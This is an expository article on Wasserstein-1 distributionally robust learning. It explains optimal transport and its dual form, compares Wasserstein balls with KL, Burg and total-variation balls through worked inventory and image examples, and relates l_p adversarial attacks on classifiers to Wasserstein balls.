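# Earth mover (Wasserstein-1) neighbourhoods in robust learning, and the role of the ground metric

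## How the earth mover's distance measures a change in data

The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance (W1), measures how far apart two probability distributions are by the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. In robust learning, which prepares models for data that change after training, W1 defines a neighbourhood of distributions around the training data, and the model has to perform well on all of them.

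Such changes are common. A hospital may read scans with a model trained on another hospital's images, and a retailer may fit a stock plan to last year's customers and apply it to next year's. Researchers call this distribution shift. The source distribution generates the training data, and the target distribution generates the data on which the model is used. The inputs or the label frequencies may change, or conditions may drift over time. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) list medical imaging and the perception systems of self-driving cars among the critical fields where distribution shift can substantially degrade a model's performance.

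### Training against a neighbourhood of distributions

A loss function ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model θ performs on the data point z, for instance by the squared error of a forecast. The expected loss is the average of ℓ(θ, z) when z follows a given distribution. Nobody knows the source distribution exactly, so the standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. ERM does not account for a target distribution that differs from the source.

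Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single distribution with a set. Write q for the nominal distribution at the centre of the set, usually the empirical distribution, and ε for the radius. The learner then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{p\,:\,W_1(p,q)\le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\ell(\theta,z).$$

For a fixed model, the inner maximum in the formula is the worst-case loss, meaning the highest expected loss over all distributions p within distance ε of q. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The set of distributions within ε of q is the Wasserstein ball, which papers also call an ambiguity set or uncertainty set.

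With a radius of zero the ball contains only q, and the method reduces to ERM. A larger radius covers more shifts but makes the model more conservative, because training accounts for shifts that may never occur. As Li and colleagues point out, a radius that is too small can leave the real target outside the ball.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) places DRO between two older approaches, stochastic programming and classical robust optimization. Stochastic programming assumes that one distribution is exactly right. Classical robust optimization ignores probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which can make it too cautious for practical use. Early work on DRO described the set of distributions by moments, such as a known mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include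 implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. A ball of distributions around the data can shrink as more data arrive, and the distance used to define the ball determines which distributions it contains.

### Moving probability at a price

The earth mover's distance between two distributions is built from a distance between single outcomes, called the ground metric. The ground metric d(x, y) sets how much it counts to move one unit of probability from outcome x to outcome y. It is a modelling choice, and it determines which shifts count as small. For temperatures it might be the difference in degrees, and for places on a map the kilometres between them. *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas, 2000) compares photographs by their colours and takes its ground metric from psychophysical studies of how different two colours look to people.

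Now picture q and p as two piles of sand of equal total mass. A transport plan, or coupling, is a complete set of shipping instructions for reshaping q into p: for each pair of outcomes i and j, it gives the amount π(i, j) that travels from i to j. In the language of probability, π is a joint distribution whose two marginals are q and p. W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_1(p,q)=\min_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi(i,j)\,d(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \pi(i,j)=q(i),\quad \sum_i \pi(i,j)=p(j).$$

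Under the constraints, the shipments out of i add up to the amount of sand q has at i, and the shipments into j add up to the amount p has at j. Sand that stays where it is counts as a shipment from i to i, over zero distance. The objective and the constraints are linear in π, so this is a linear program. With ten outcomes, it has 100 unknowns and 20 equations. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

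The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 for earth that builders dig up in one place and pile up in another. In his version, everything at a point goes to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich's couplings let the mass at one point split between several destinations, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) explains. Vershik (2005) traces the general problem, its dual and the test for an optimal plan to a note Kantorovich published in 1942. Computer vision researchers used the idea in 1989 to compare grey-scale images, and Rubner and colleagues adopted the name "earth mover's distance" at Jorge Stolfi's suggestion.

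### The dual form

A second definition of the earth mover's distance uses functions instead of transport plans. Kuhn and colleagues explain it with a haulier who buys sand from its owner at each origin x for a price g(x) and sells it back at each destination y for a price f(y). The owner accepts only if f(y) − g(x) is at most d(x, y) for every pair, since otherwise moving the sand without help would be cheaper. By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the haulier's largest possible profit under this condition equals the cost of the cheapest transport plan.

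When the transport price is a metric, one list of prices is enough. Suppose the buying prices g are fixed. The haulier can then raise the selling price f(y) up to the smallest value of g(x) + d(x, y) over all origins x. As y varies, each of these expressions changes by at most one unit per unit of ground distance, and so does their minimum. A function with this property is 1-Lipschitz: its Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which it can change per unit of ground distance, is at most one. Conversely, once f is 1-Lipschitz, the lowest buying prices that the condition permits are the values of f itself. The two lists merge, and what remains is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula:

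$$W_1(p,q)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \bigl(\mathbb{E}_p f-\mathbb{E}_q f\bigr).$$

In words, W1 is the largest gap in expectation that any 1-Lipschitz function can show between the two distributions.

Half of this result has a one-line proof. Let π be any plan that turns q into p, and let X and Y be the origin and destination of a random grain of sand. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, the gap in expectation, which is the average of f(Y) − f(X), cannot exceed the average of d(X, Y), the average distance the plan moves a grain. Every 1-Lipschitz function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, and every plan gives an upper bound. If a function and a plan give the same value, both are optimal.

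The dual form also implies that if a model's loss has Lipschitz constant L, a shift of size W1 can raise its expected loss by at most L times W1. This bound is the starting point for computing the worst-case loss.

### Related distances

Raising the ground distance to a power before averaging gives the Wasserstein distance of order p. To keep the letter p for a distribution, the formula here writes the order as r:

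$$W_r(p,q)=\Bigl(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\, d(X,Y)^r\Bigr)^{1/r}.$$

Higher orders give more weight to long moves, and for any fixed pair of distributions the distance never falls as the order rises. In the limit, the average drops out:

$$W_\infty(p,q)=\min_{\pi}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}_{\pi}\, d(X,Y).$$

The essential supremum is the length of the longest move that the plan makes with positive probability. W∞ depends only on this length, so it is the same whether half of the probability moves that far or a thousandth of it.

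Two other measures in wide use compare the probabilities that p and q give to the same outcome or event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}.$$

It is infinite as soon as p gives positive probability to an outcome that q rules out. It is also asymmetric: exchanging p and q generally changes the value, so the order of the arguments matters. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event A:

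$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\max_{A}\,\lvert p(A)-q(A)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert p(i)-q(i)\rvert,$$

where the second expression holds for discrete outcomes.

Total variation is also a transport distance. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it equals the minimum transport cost when every move between two different outcomes costs 1, however far apart they are. The cost of a plan is then the share of the sand that moves. In the dual view, total variation is the largest gap in expectation over all functions with values between 0 and 1, including functions that jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring outcomes. W1 allows only functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by at most the ground distance between them.

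### Ordered outcomes

For outcomes on a line, with the ordinary distance |x − y| as ground metric, there is no need to solve a linear program. Let F_p(x) be the cumulative distribution function of p, the probability of an outcome no greater than x, and define F_q in the same way. Then

$$W_1(p,q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\lvert F_p(x)-F_q(x)\rvert\,dx,$$

which is the area between the two cumulative curves.

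The distance equals the integral because any plan must carry at least the difference between F_q(x) and F_p(x), the amounts that q and p put to the left of x, across each point x. Adding up these differences over all x gives the integral, so no plan can have a smaller total. The plan that keeps the sand in order attains this minimum, matching the lowest tenth of q with the lowest tenth of p, and so on upwards. *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*, a note from 2021, reaches the same conclusion through copulas, functions that describe how two random variables depend on each other. According to Wu, no comparably direct formula exists in higher dimensions, where there is no single order in which to match the sand.

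*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses the area formula to give an easy proof that the distance from a distribution to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to the mixture's components. So a mixture of distributions from a Wasserstein ball stays in the ball. The general dual form shows that this convexity also holds for distributions that are not on the real line.

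### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells between 1 and 10 units of a product per day. In its records, demand was 1 unit on half the days and 2 units on the other half, so q(1) = q(2) = 0.5. A short move shifts a tenth of the probability from 2 units to 3, and a long move shifts the same tenth from 2 units to 10. The ground metric is the difference in units.

The total variation distance is 0.1 for both moves, because each lowers the probability of selling exactly 2 units from 0.5 to 0.4 and no event's probability changes by more.

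The KL divergence is the same for both moves, in either direction. Both moves give probability 0.1 to an outcome that never occurs under q, so KL(p‖q) is infinite for both. In the other direction, only outcome 2 contributes, so both moves give KL(q‖p) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.112 with natural logarithms.

W1 is the least work, measured as mass times distance, that any transport plan needs. For the long move, the best plan leaves 0.5 at outcome 1 and 0.4 at outcome 2, and carries 0.1 from outcome 2 to outcome 10, a distance of 8, so W1 is 0.8. Another plan could carry 0.1 from outcome 1 to outcome 10 and refill the gap with 0.1 from outcome 2, but this takes 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. For the short move, the best plan carries 0.1 over a distance of 1, so W1 is 0.1. Monge's original rule would allow no plan here, because the sand at outcome 2 has to split.

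Here W1 is the area between the cumulative curves before and after the move. For the short move, the curves differ by 0.1 only between 2 and 3, so W1 is 0.1. For the long move, they differ by 0.1 from 2 to 10, so W1 is 0.8.

Suppose the shop keeps 2 units in stock and loses one euro for each customer it turns away. Its loss is then max(0, z − 2), a 1-Lipschitz function of demand z. The expected loss is 0 under q, 0.1 after the short move and 0.8 after the long one. These increases equal the costs of the two plans, so by the dual form of W1 both plans are optimal.

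| Measure | 0.1 moves from 2 to 3 | 0.1 moves from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | infinite | infinite |
| $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| W1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| W2 | 0.32 | 2.53 |
| W∞ | 1 | 8 |

The long move costs the shop eight times as much as the short one. W1 reflects this, but KL divergence and total variation cannot, because their formulas don't take into account that 3 is closer to 2 than 10 is. Rubner and colleagues found the same problem with images. In their example, which compares two pairs of grey-level histograms, the bin-by-bin differences sum to 2 for the pair that looks more alike and 1 for the pair that looks less alike. Finer bins make the problem worse, because similar shades then fall into different bins and never match.

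A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the shop's records contains the distribution produced by the short move but not the one produced by the long move. The ball still includes a distribution in which demand is 10 units about one day in 80, because moving 0.0125 of the probability from 2 to 10 also gives a distance of 0.1.

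## Moving probability versus reweighting it: Wasserstein, KL and total variation balls

A KL ball around the shop's sales records contains only distributions that reweight 1 unit against 2, because the shop has never sold more than 2 units in a day. It excludes both the short move and the long one, however large its radius. A total variation ball that contains the short move also contains the long one. The choice of ball therefore determines which shifts a learner can prepare for.

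### Reweighting the data

KL divergence and total variation belong to a family called φ-divergences, or f-divergences. Each member takes a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and averages it over the ratios of the two distributions' probabilities:

$$D_\phi(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i q(i)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}\right).$$

Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives KL(p‖q), and φ(t) = ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Burg entropy uses φ(t) = −log t and equals the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p).

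An outcome missing from the data has q(i) = 0, so the ratio p(i)/q(i) is undefined. By convention, giving such an outcome probability a increases the divergence by a times the limit of φ(t)/t as t goes to infinity. The limit is infinite for KL(p‖q), ½ for total variation and zero for Burg entropy. KL balls therefore exclude every distribution that gives probability to an unseen outcome, while Burg and total variation balls include some.

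Suppose q puts weight 1/N on each of N different training examples. Every distribution in a KL ball around q then reweights the same N examples. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe training as a game in which an adversary reweights the losses and the learner then minimises their weighted average. The worst weights in a KL ball are proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and γ is a constant that shrinks as the radius grows. A smaller γ shifts more weight to examples with high losses. Putting all the weight on one example gives the largest possible divergence, log N (about 6.9 for a thousand examples), so increasing the radius beyond that adds no new distributions.

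Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that a KL ball around discrete data contains no continuous distributions. If a quantity such as temperature has a continuous true distribution, that distribution therefore lies outside every KL ball around a sample. Analysts usually sort the outcomes into bins first, but a bin with no sample points then has zero probability under every distribution in the ball.

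### New outcomes at a flat price

Kuhn and colleagues call the Burg ball a likelihood ambiguity set. When the possible outcomes are discrete, it contains exactly the distributions under which the observed sample has at least a given likelihood. Each distribution must give some probability to every observed outcome, but it can put the rest on outcomes that were not observed.

The smallest divergence that moves a total probability a to unseen outcomes is −log(1 − a), which comes from multiplying all the observed probabilities by 1 − a. A Burg ball of radius ε therefore lets up to 1 − e^(−ε) of the probability go to unseen outcomes, or 9.5% at a radius of 0.1. All of it may go to a single outcome, however far that outcome is from the observed ones, because the divergence doesn't depend on distance. For the shop, the full 9.5% could equally go to a demand of 10 units or a demand of 3.

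Total variation also ignores how far probability moves, since it is W1 with the distance between any two different outcomes set to 1. Any transport plan from p to q must move at least the total excess of q over p, summed over the outcomes where q is larger. This total equals the total variation distance, and an optimal plan moves exactly that much.

The same argument extends to other ground metrics. If the distances between different outcomes all lie between s and D, then W1 is at least s times and at most D times the total variation distance. For the shop's ten demand levels, s is 1 and D is 9. For 256 shades of grey, s is still 1 but D is 255, so W1 can be up to 255 times the total variation distance.

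For a fixed model, the worst distribution in a total variation ball moves a share ε of the probability from the outcomes with the lowest losses to the outcome with the highest loss. This is a reasonable way to model corrupted data. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to Huber's contamination model in robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the sample comes from an arbitrary distribution.

Planning for the average of the sample works badly when failures are rare, because small samples contain few failures or none. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) considers a small network in which a planner buys capacity before knowing which of three intermediate nodes will fail. Each unit of unmet demand costs 1,000. In this example, planning for the sample average needs at least 1,000 observations to come within 5% of the best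 possible cost.

A total variation ball of any radius does no better than the sample average in this example, and sometimes does worse. Its worst-case distributions use only the observed states and the state in which the whole network is down. No capacity is usable in that state, so the penalty is the same for every plan and doesn't help the planner choose between them. Subramanyam and his co-authors also tried a Wasserstein ball whose ground metric counts the nodes that differ between two states. A single failure is then a third as far from normal operation as the loss of all three nodes. With a radius of 0.001, the resulting plans clearly outperformed the sample average and varied less from sample to sample.

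### Relabelling the outcomes

A φ-divergence does not depend on how far probability moves between outcomes, because renaming the outcomes leaves it unchanged. Suppose every outcome i gets a new name T(i), and no two outcomes share a name. Both distributions give T(i) the probability they used to give i, so the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome stays the same. The sum that defines the divergence therefore has the same terms, perhaps in a different order.

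The property also holds for continuous data. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that a smooth invertible change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. More generally, *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) proves that the divergence is unchanged by any transformation, invertible or not, whose output determines the ratio.

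Shuffling the numbers on the shop's demand levels therefore leaves the φ-divergence between any two distributions unchanged, so the divergence cannot depend on which outcomes are neighbours. The blog post *KL Divergence, Geometric Naturalness, and Optimal Transport* (Fruit of Preterition) gives an example with three outcomes. One distribution has probabilities ½, ½ and 0, and the other has ¼, ¼ and ½. The KL divergence of the first from the second is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the three outcomes are. With the ordinary distance between numbers, W1 is 0.75 if the outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, and 497.25 if they are 1, 10 and 1000.

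A KL ball is invariant under one-to-one changes of variable, which can be useful. If an economist switches from income to log income, the KL ball stays the same, but the Wasserstein ball changes because equal steps in log income are unequal steps in income. Unlike KL, W1 requires the analyst to choose a distance, and without good grounds for one, the Wasserstein ball rests on an arbitrary choice.

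### Grey-level histograms

Gao and Kleywegt use three photographs to show how much ignoring distance can matter. The first is the true image. The second comes from a device that loses contrast, making black pixels somewhat whiter and white pixels somewhat blacker. The third is so dark that few details are visible. A histogram over the 256 grey levels summarises each image, and the decision maker has only the histogram of the low-contrast image, which serves as the nominal distribution q.

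| Distance from the low-contrast image | True image | Dark image |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | 5.05 | 2.33 |
| W1, in grey levels | 30.7 | 84.0 |

A KL ball contains neither image at a radius below 2.33, only the dark image between 2.33 and 5.05, and both images from 5.05 upwards. A decision maker who uses a KL ball large enough to include the true image must therefore also guard against the dark one, which is irrelevant. A W1 ball with any radius from 30.7 up to just under 84.0 includes the true image but not the dark one.

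A loss of contrast shifts pixels along the grey scale by about 12% of the range on average. This shift can change the count in almost every bin, and therefore the ratios, even though no pixel moves very far.

Gao and Kleywegt built the example to make this point, and its error is a movement along the scale, which is the kind of change W1 measures. The example proves that KL divergence can rank two candidates in the wrong order, but three images cannot show how often this happens with real data.

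### The newsvendor test

Gao and Kleywegt's second comparison uses the newsvendor problem, a standard test case in inventory theory. A seller chooses a stock level x before knowing the demand z, and pays a cost for each unsold unit and each unit of unmet demand. They set both costs to 1, which makes the loss |x − z|, and let demand be any whole number from 0 to 100.

They drew samples of 50 and 500 from two distributions. One was Binomial(100, 0.5), which clusters symmetrically around 50. The other was a geometric distribution with parameter 0.1, cut off at 100, in which low demand is common and high demand is rare. Around each sample they placed a Wasserstein ball and a Burg ball. For a fair comparison, they chose the radii so that each ball covered the true distribution with probability above 95%.

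For the binomial data, the best stock level is close to 50 and demand is equally costly on either side of it, so one would expect the worst case to have two humps, one for low demand and one for high. The Wasserstein worst case had this shape, with smooth tails, at both sample sizes. The Burg worst case was lopsided and had gaps, with a large spike at a demand of exactly 100. For the sample of 50 observations the spike was huge, and Gao and Kleywegt judge the resulting decision too conservative. For the geometric data, the Wasserstein worst case combined a peak at low demand with a heavy upper tail, and the Burg worst case again had spikes at the boundary.

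The spike appears because the divergence ignores how far a new outcome is from the sample. When a divergence admits new outcomes, an adversary has no reason to use any except the one with the highest loss, so the worst-case distribution adds at most one outcome to those in the sample. In the newsvendor problem, this outcome lies at the upper limit the analyst chose for the range. Raising that limit from 100 to 200 would move the spike to 200, and the Burg ball would allow just as much probability there. In a W1 ball, moving probability from 50 to 200 uses up three times as much of the radius as moving it from 50 to 100, so the same radius allows a third as much probability to move.

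But the contrast between the two balls is weaker than it looks in the plots. With the loss |x − z|, moving demand away from x raises the loss by one for each unit of distance. A small spike at 100 therefore raises the expected loss as much as many short moves that add up to the same W1 distance, and the smooth worst case is only one of several equally bad distributions. The W1 ball allows distant spikes, but the farther away a spike is, the smaller it must be. Gao and Kleywegt also judge the worst-case distributions by how realistic they look, and do not compare what the two stocking decisions cost on new demand.

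### Where reweighting fits better

Some shifts change how often each kind of case occurs but not the cases themselves. Suppose one clinic has two equal groups of patients, with a measurement of 0 in one group and 100 in the other. A second clinic sees the same groups in a 60/40 mix. The KL divergence of the new mix from the old is only 0.02, but the W1 distance is 10, because a tenth of the probability must move a distance of 100. A Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the new mix also contains distributions in which every patient's measurement has drifted by 10 units. If only the mix can change, the learner loses accuracy by guarding against drift that cannot occur.

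Unordered categories may have no sensible distance between them. Blood groups have no natural order, and the numbers a language model assigns to words are only labels. Fruit of Preterition argues against KL divergence for real-valued data but accepts it for labels of this kind. An analyst who prefers a transport distance and has no reason to treat any pair as closer than another can set the distance between every pair to 1, which makes the transport distance equal to total variation.

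Burg balls also have strong statistical support, which the newsvendor test does not show. Kuhn and colleagues report that, for large samples, a Burg ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N gives the least conservative upper confidence bound on the true expected loss at a fixed confidence level. This result covers sampling error when training and future data come from the same source, but not a shift to a different source. It is a good reason to use Burg balls when the sample is small relative to the problem and nothing else is expected to change.

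### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, a divergence ball over individual examples can fail to add any protection. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. With this loss, all an adversary can usefully do is shift weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. The result depends on the radius and on the classifier's error rate e under the training distribution, and on nothing else about the classifier. For a KL ball, the worst-case error rate is the largest e′ that satisfies

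$$e'\log\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\log\frac{1-e'}{1-e}\le\varepsilon.$$

At a radius of 0.5, a training error of 10% becomes a worst-case error of just under 50%, and 20% becomes 66%. The classifier with the lower training error still has the lower worst-case error. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for φ-divergences in general, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%, so minimising either error also minimises the other.

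In practice, training replaces the 0-1 loss with a smoother one, such as the logistic loss, and the result then needs further conditions. If the model can represent any function and training has access to the true source distribution, robust training with the common smooth losses gives the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier, at least on the inputs that keep some weight in the worst case. Hu and colleagues concede that these assumptions are strong.

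For finite data and limited models with a single numerical output, they show that ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle at any point where robust training can. A steeper loss puts more emphasis on the examples the model gets most wrong, so in classification the main effect may be greater sensitivity to outliers. In regression, where training and testing use the same loss, the steeper loss can make a model more robust, although outliers remain a danger.

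The argument does not apply to Wasserstein balls, because the adversary can also push correctly classified inputs across the decision boundary. How much of the ball's radius this uses depends on how far away the boundary is. Two classifiers with the same training error can therefore have different worst-case errors.

Hu and colleagues keep the divergence but let the adversary change only the weights of whole groups of training data. The user defines these groups, for instance by class, sub-category or place of collection. For the Pearson divergence, φ(t) = (t − 1)², and a small radius, the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus √ε times the standard deviation of the error across groups. If two classifiers have the same average error, the one that performs more evenly across groups now has the lower worst-case error.

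They compared the methods on eight data sets, using linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions for three of their twelve comparisons. "Worst mix" is the error after the least favourable reweighting of the groups that the radius allows.

| Data set and grouping | Error | Ordinary training | KL ball over examples | KL ball over groups |
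|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult, by class | average | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| adult, by class | worst mix | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter, by sub-category | average | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 |
| letter, by sub-category | worst mix | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| satimage, by class | average | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| satimage, by class | worst mix | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Reweighting groups gave the lowest worst-mix error in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except satimage by class. It usually raised the average error somewhat, and nearly doubled it on the letter data. Reweighting single examples raised the average error in all twelve comparisons and lowered the worst-mix error in only two. The group method did well partly because the test used the same groups and radius as the training, so a user who picks the wrong groups can't count on the same result.

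### Moving and reweighting together

A shift can change both the mix of cases and the cases themselves, as when a second clinic sees different patients and also uses a different scanner. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, propose a measure that prices both changes:

$$D^c(p\,\Vert\,q)=\inf_{\eta}\ \bigl\{D(\eta\,\Vert\,q)+C(\eta,p)\bigr\}.$$

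Here D is a divergence such as KL, and C is the minimum transport cost under a ground cost c. To get from q to p, we first reweight q into an intermediate distribution η, then move probability to turn η into p. The infimum is over all choices of η.

In the clinic example, suppose the mix changes to 60% and 40% and the new scanner also adds 1 to every measurement. The KL divergence is infinite, because the values 1 and 101 never occurred before. W1 is 10.8, mostly because of the change in the mix. The combined measure is at most 1.02, with 0.02 for reweighting the groups and 1 for moving every measurement by one unit.

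The intermediate distribution may equal p or q, so the combined measure never exceeds either the pure divergence or the pure transport cost. A combined ball therefore contains both the divergence ball and the transport ball of the same radius. Since the formula adds a divergence to a distance, the scale of the ground cost determines how much moving probability counts relative to reweighting it, and the user has to choose that scale.

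The worst-case loss over a combined ball reduces to a manageable formula. With KL as the divergence, it is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Bigl\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\exp\bigl(\ell_\lambda(z)/\lambda\bigr)\Bigr\},\qquad \ell_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\bigl\{\ell(\theta,z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\bigr\}.$$

The function on the right moves each training example z to the point z′ where the loss minus a penalty for the move is highest. The exponential then gives more weight to the examples where this difference is highest. Besides the model's parameters, training fits only the number λ, or two numbers for other φ-divergences, so the reweighting adds little computation.

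Birrell and Ebrahimi added the reweighting step to existing adversarial training methods, which train a model on deliberately altered inputs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, it improved performance against AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, by 1.9% and 2.1% respectively. These results suggest that the extra weight on vulnerable examples helps. However, the attacks alter single images, so the experiments do not test a change in the mix of cases, which was the reason for adding reweighting in the clinic example.

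Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, supply the first finite-sample guarantees for training with these balls. They compare the lowest worst-case loss around a sample of size n with the lowest worst-case loss around the true source distribution. The probability that the first exceeds the second by more than an error term plus t is at most

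$$e^{-2nt^2/\beta^2}+e^{-2nt^2/(\beta k)^2}+\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2},$$

and the same bound holds for a gap in the other direction. In this formula, β is an upper bound on the loss, p_y is the share of class y, and p_0 is a constant below the smallest of these shares. The constant k depends on the divergence, on p_0 and on the largest finite transport cost. The error term grows with the complexity of the set of models and, under suitable assumptions, tends to zero as n increases.

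The sum over classes reflects the risk that an adversary will reweight the classes so that one has most of the weight. The estimate is therefore reliable only if the sample contains enough examples of every class. If a class is rare, p_0 is small and the bound needs more data. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the model trained on the sample also comes close to the lowest worst-case loss around the true distribution. Guarantees for an earlier way of combining transport with divergences were weaker. They showed that the worst-case loss computed from the sample is probably an upper bound, but not that it converges to the true value.

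The theorems apply to classification with a finite number of labels, and the transport step may change an input but not its label. The loss must be bounded and Lipschitz in the input. The conditions on the divergence hold for KL and for the α-divergences with α above 1, which use powers of the probability ratio. The guarantee covers a ball around the source distribution, so the user has to choose a radius and a ground cost that place the target distribution inside that ball.

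## A limit on every input versus an average budget: l_p attacks and Wasserstein adversaries

AutoAttack and similar tests of image classifiers let an attacker change every image, but each by only up to a fixed amount. A W1 ball limits the average change, so the attacker can leave most images unchanged and change a few a great deal. Papers describe both as robustness within a radius ε, although the same ε can mean very different amounts of protection.

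### The norm and the order

Two choices define such a limit, and one is the norm used to measure a change to the input. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of three colours at 32 × 32 pixels. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any of these numbers, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker alter all of them by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows as more numbers are altered. Changing a third of the numbers by 4/255 each gives an l∞ norm of 4/255 and an l2 norm of about 0.5. Both belong to the l_p family, in which the norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the sizes of the changes.

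The other choice is whether the limit applies to each input or to an average over all inputs. This depends on the order r of the Wasserstein distance: W1 limits the average move, W2 the root mean square of the moves, and W∞ the longest move. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe the order as setting the attacker's flexibility across images, and the norm as setting the flexibility across pixels. Any norm can go with any order. (Some attacks use a transport distance in place of the norm, to price the movement of brightness between the pixels of a single image.)

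### An l_p attack is a W∞ ball

In classification, a data point is an input x with a label y. An l_p attack changes the input but keeps the label, which corresponds to the ground metric

$$d\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)=\begin{cases}\lVert x-x'\rVert_p & \text{if } y=y',\\ \infty & \text{if } y\neq y'.\end{cases}$$

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that an attacker who can move each input by at most ε causes the same worst-case loss as one who can choose any distribution in the W∞ ball of radius ε.

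To see why, take any attack that never moves an input farther than ε. The attack is a transport plan from the original data to the attacked data, so the attacked data lie in the W∞ ball of radius ε. Conversely, every distribution in the ball can be reached by a plan whose longest move is at most ε. An attacker can follow that plan input by input, choosing at random wherever the plan splits an input between several destinations. Since the expected loss depends only on the attacked data, the two worst cases are equal. Staib and Jegelka had published a version of this result in 2017, but it implicitly assumed that a single deterministic rule always attains the worst case.

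The Wasserstein distance never decreases as its order rises, so the W1 ball of a given radius contains the W2 ball, which contains the W∞ ball. An adversary with an average budget can therefore do everything a per-input attacker can do at the same radius, and usually more.

W∞ balls are also a poor way to allow for sampling error. Pydi and Jog, citing Bertsimas and colleagues, note that no W∞ ball around a sample contains a source distribution with unbounded support. A sample is bounded, and moving its mass a limited distance cannot make it unbounded.

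### The worst-case error as a knapsack problem

For a fixed classifier and the 0-1 loss, the worst case over a W1 ball around a finite sample has an exact solution. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) starts from each example's distance to misclassification, dᵢ, which is the ground distance from example i to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. This distance is zero if the classifier already misclassifies example i.

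An adversary gains nothing by moving an example farther than dᵢ, or by moving it somewhere the classifier still gets right. The only remaining decision is how much of each example's weight to move. If wᵢ is the weight of example i and vᵢ is the part that moves, the worst-case error is

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i v_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad 0\le v_i\le w_i.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which divisible goods are chosen to maximise the value in a bag of limited capacity. Every unit of probability that moves adds the same amount to the error, so the adversary starts with the examples nearest the decision boundary and works outwards until the budget runs out, splitting at most one example. For W_r with a finite order r, the same method works with dᵢʳ and εʳ in place of dᵢ and ε. For W∞ there is no shared budget, and the adversary moves every example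 with dᵢ ≤ ε.

Suppose ten correctly classified examples have equal weights and lie at distances 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 from misclassification, and the radius is 0.05. An example that reaches the boundary counts as misclassified.

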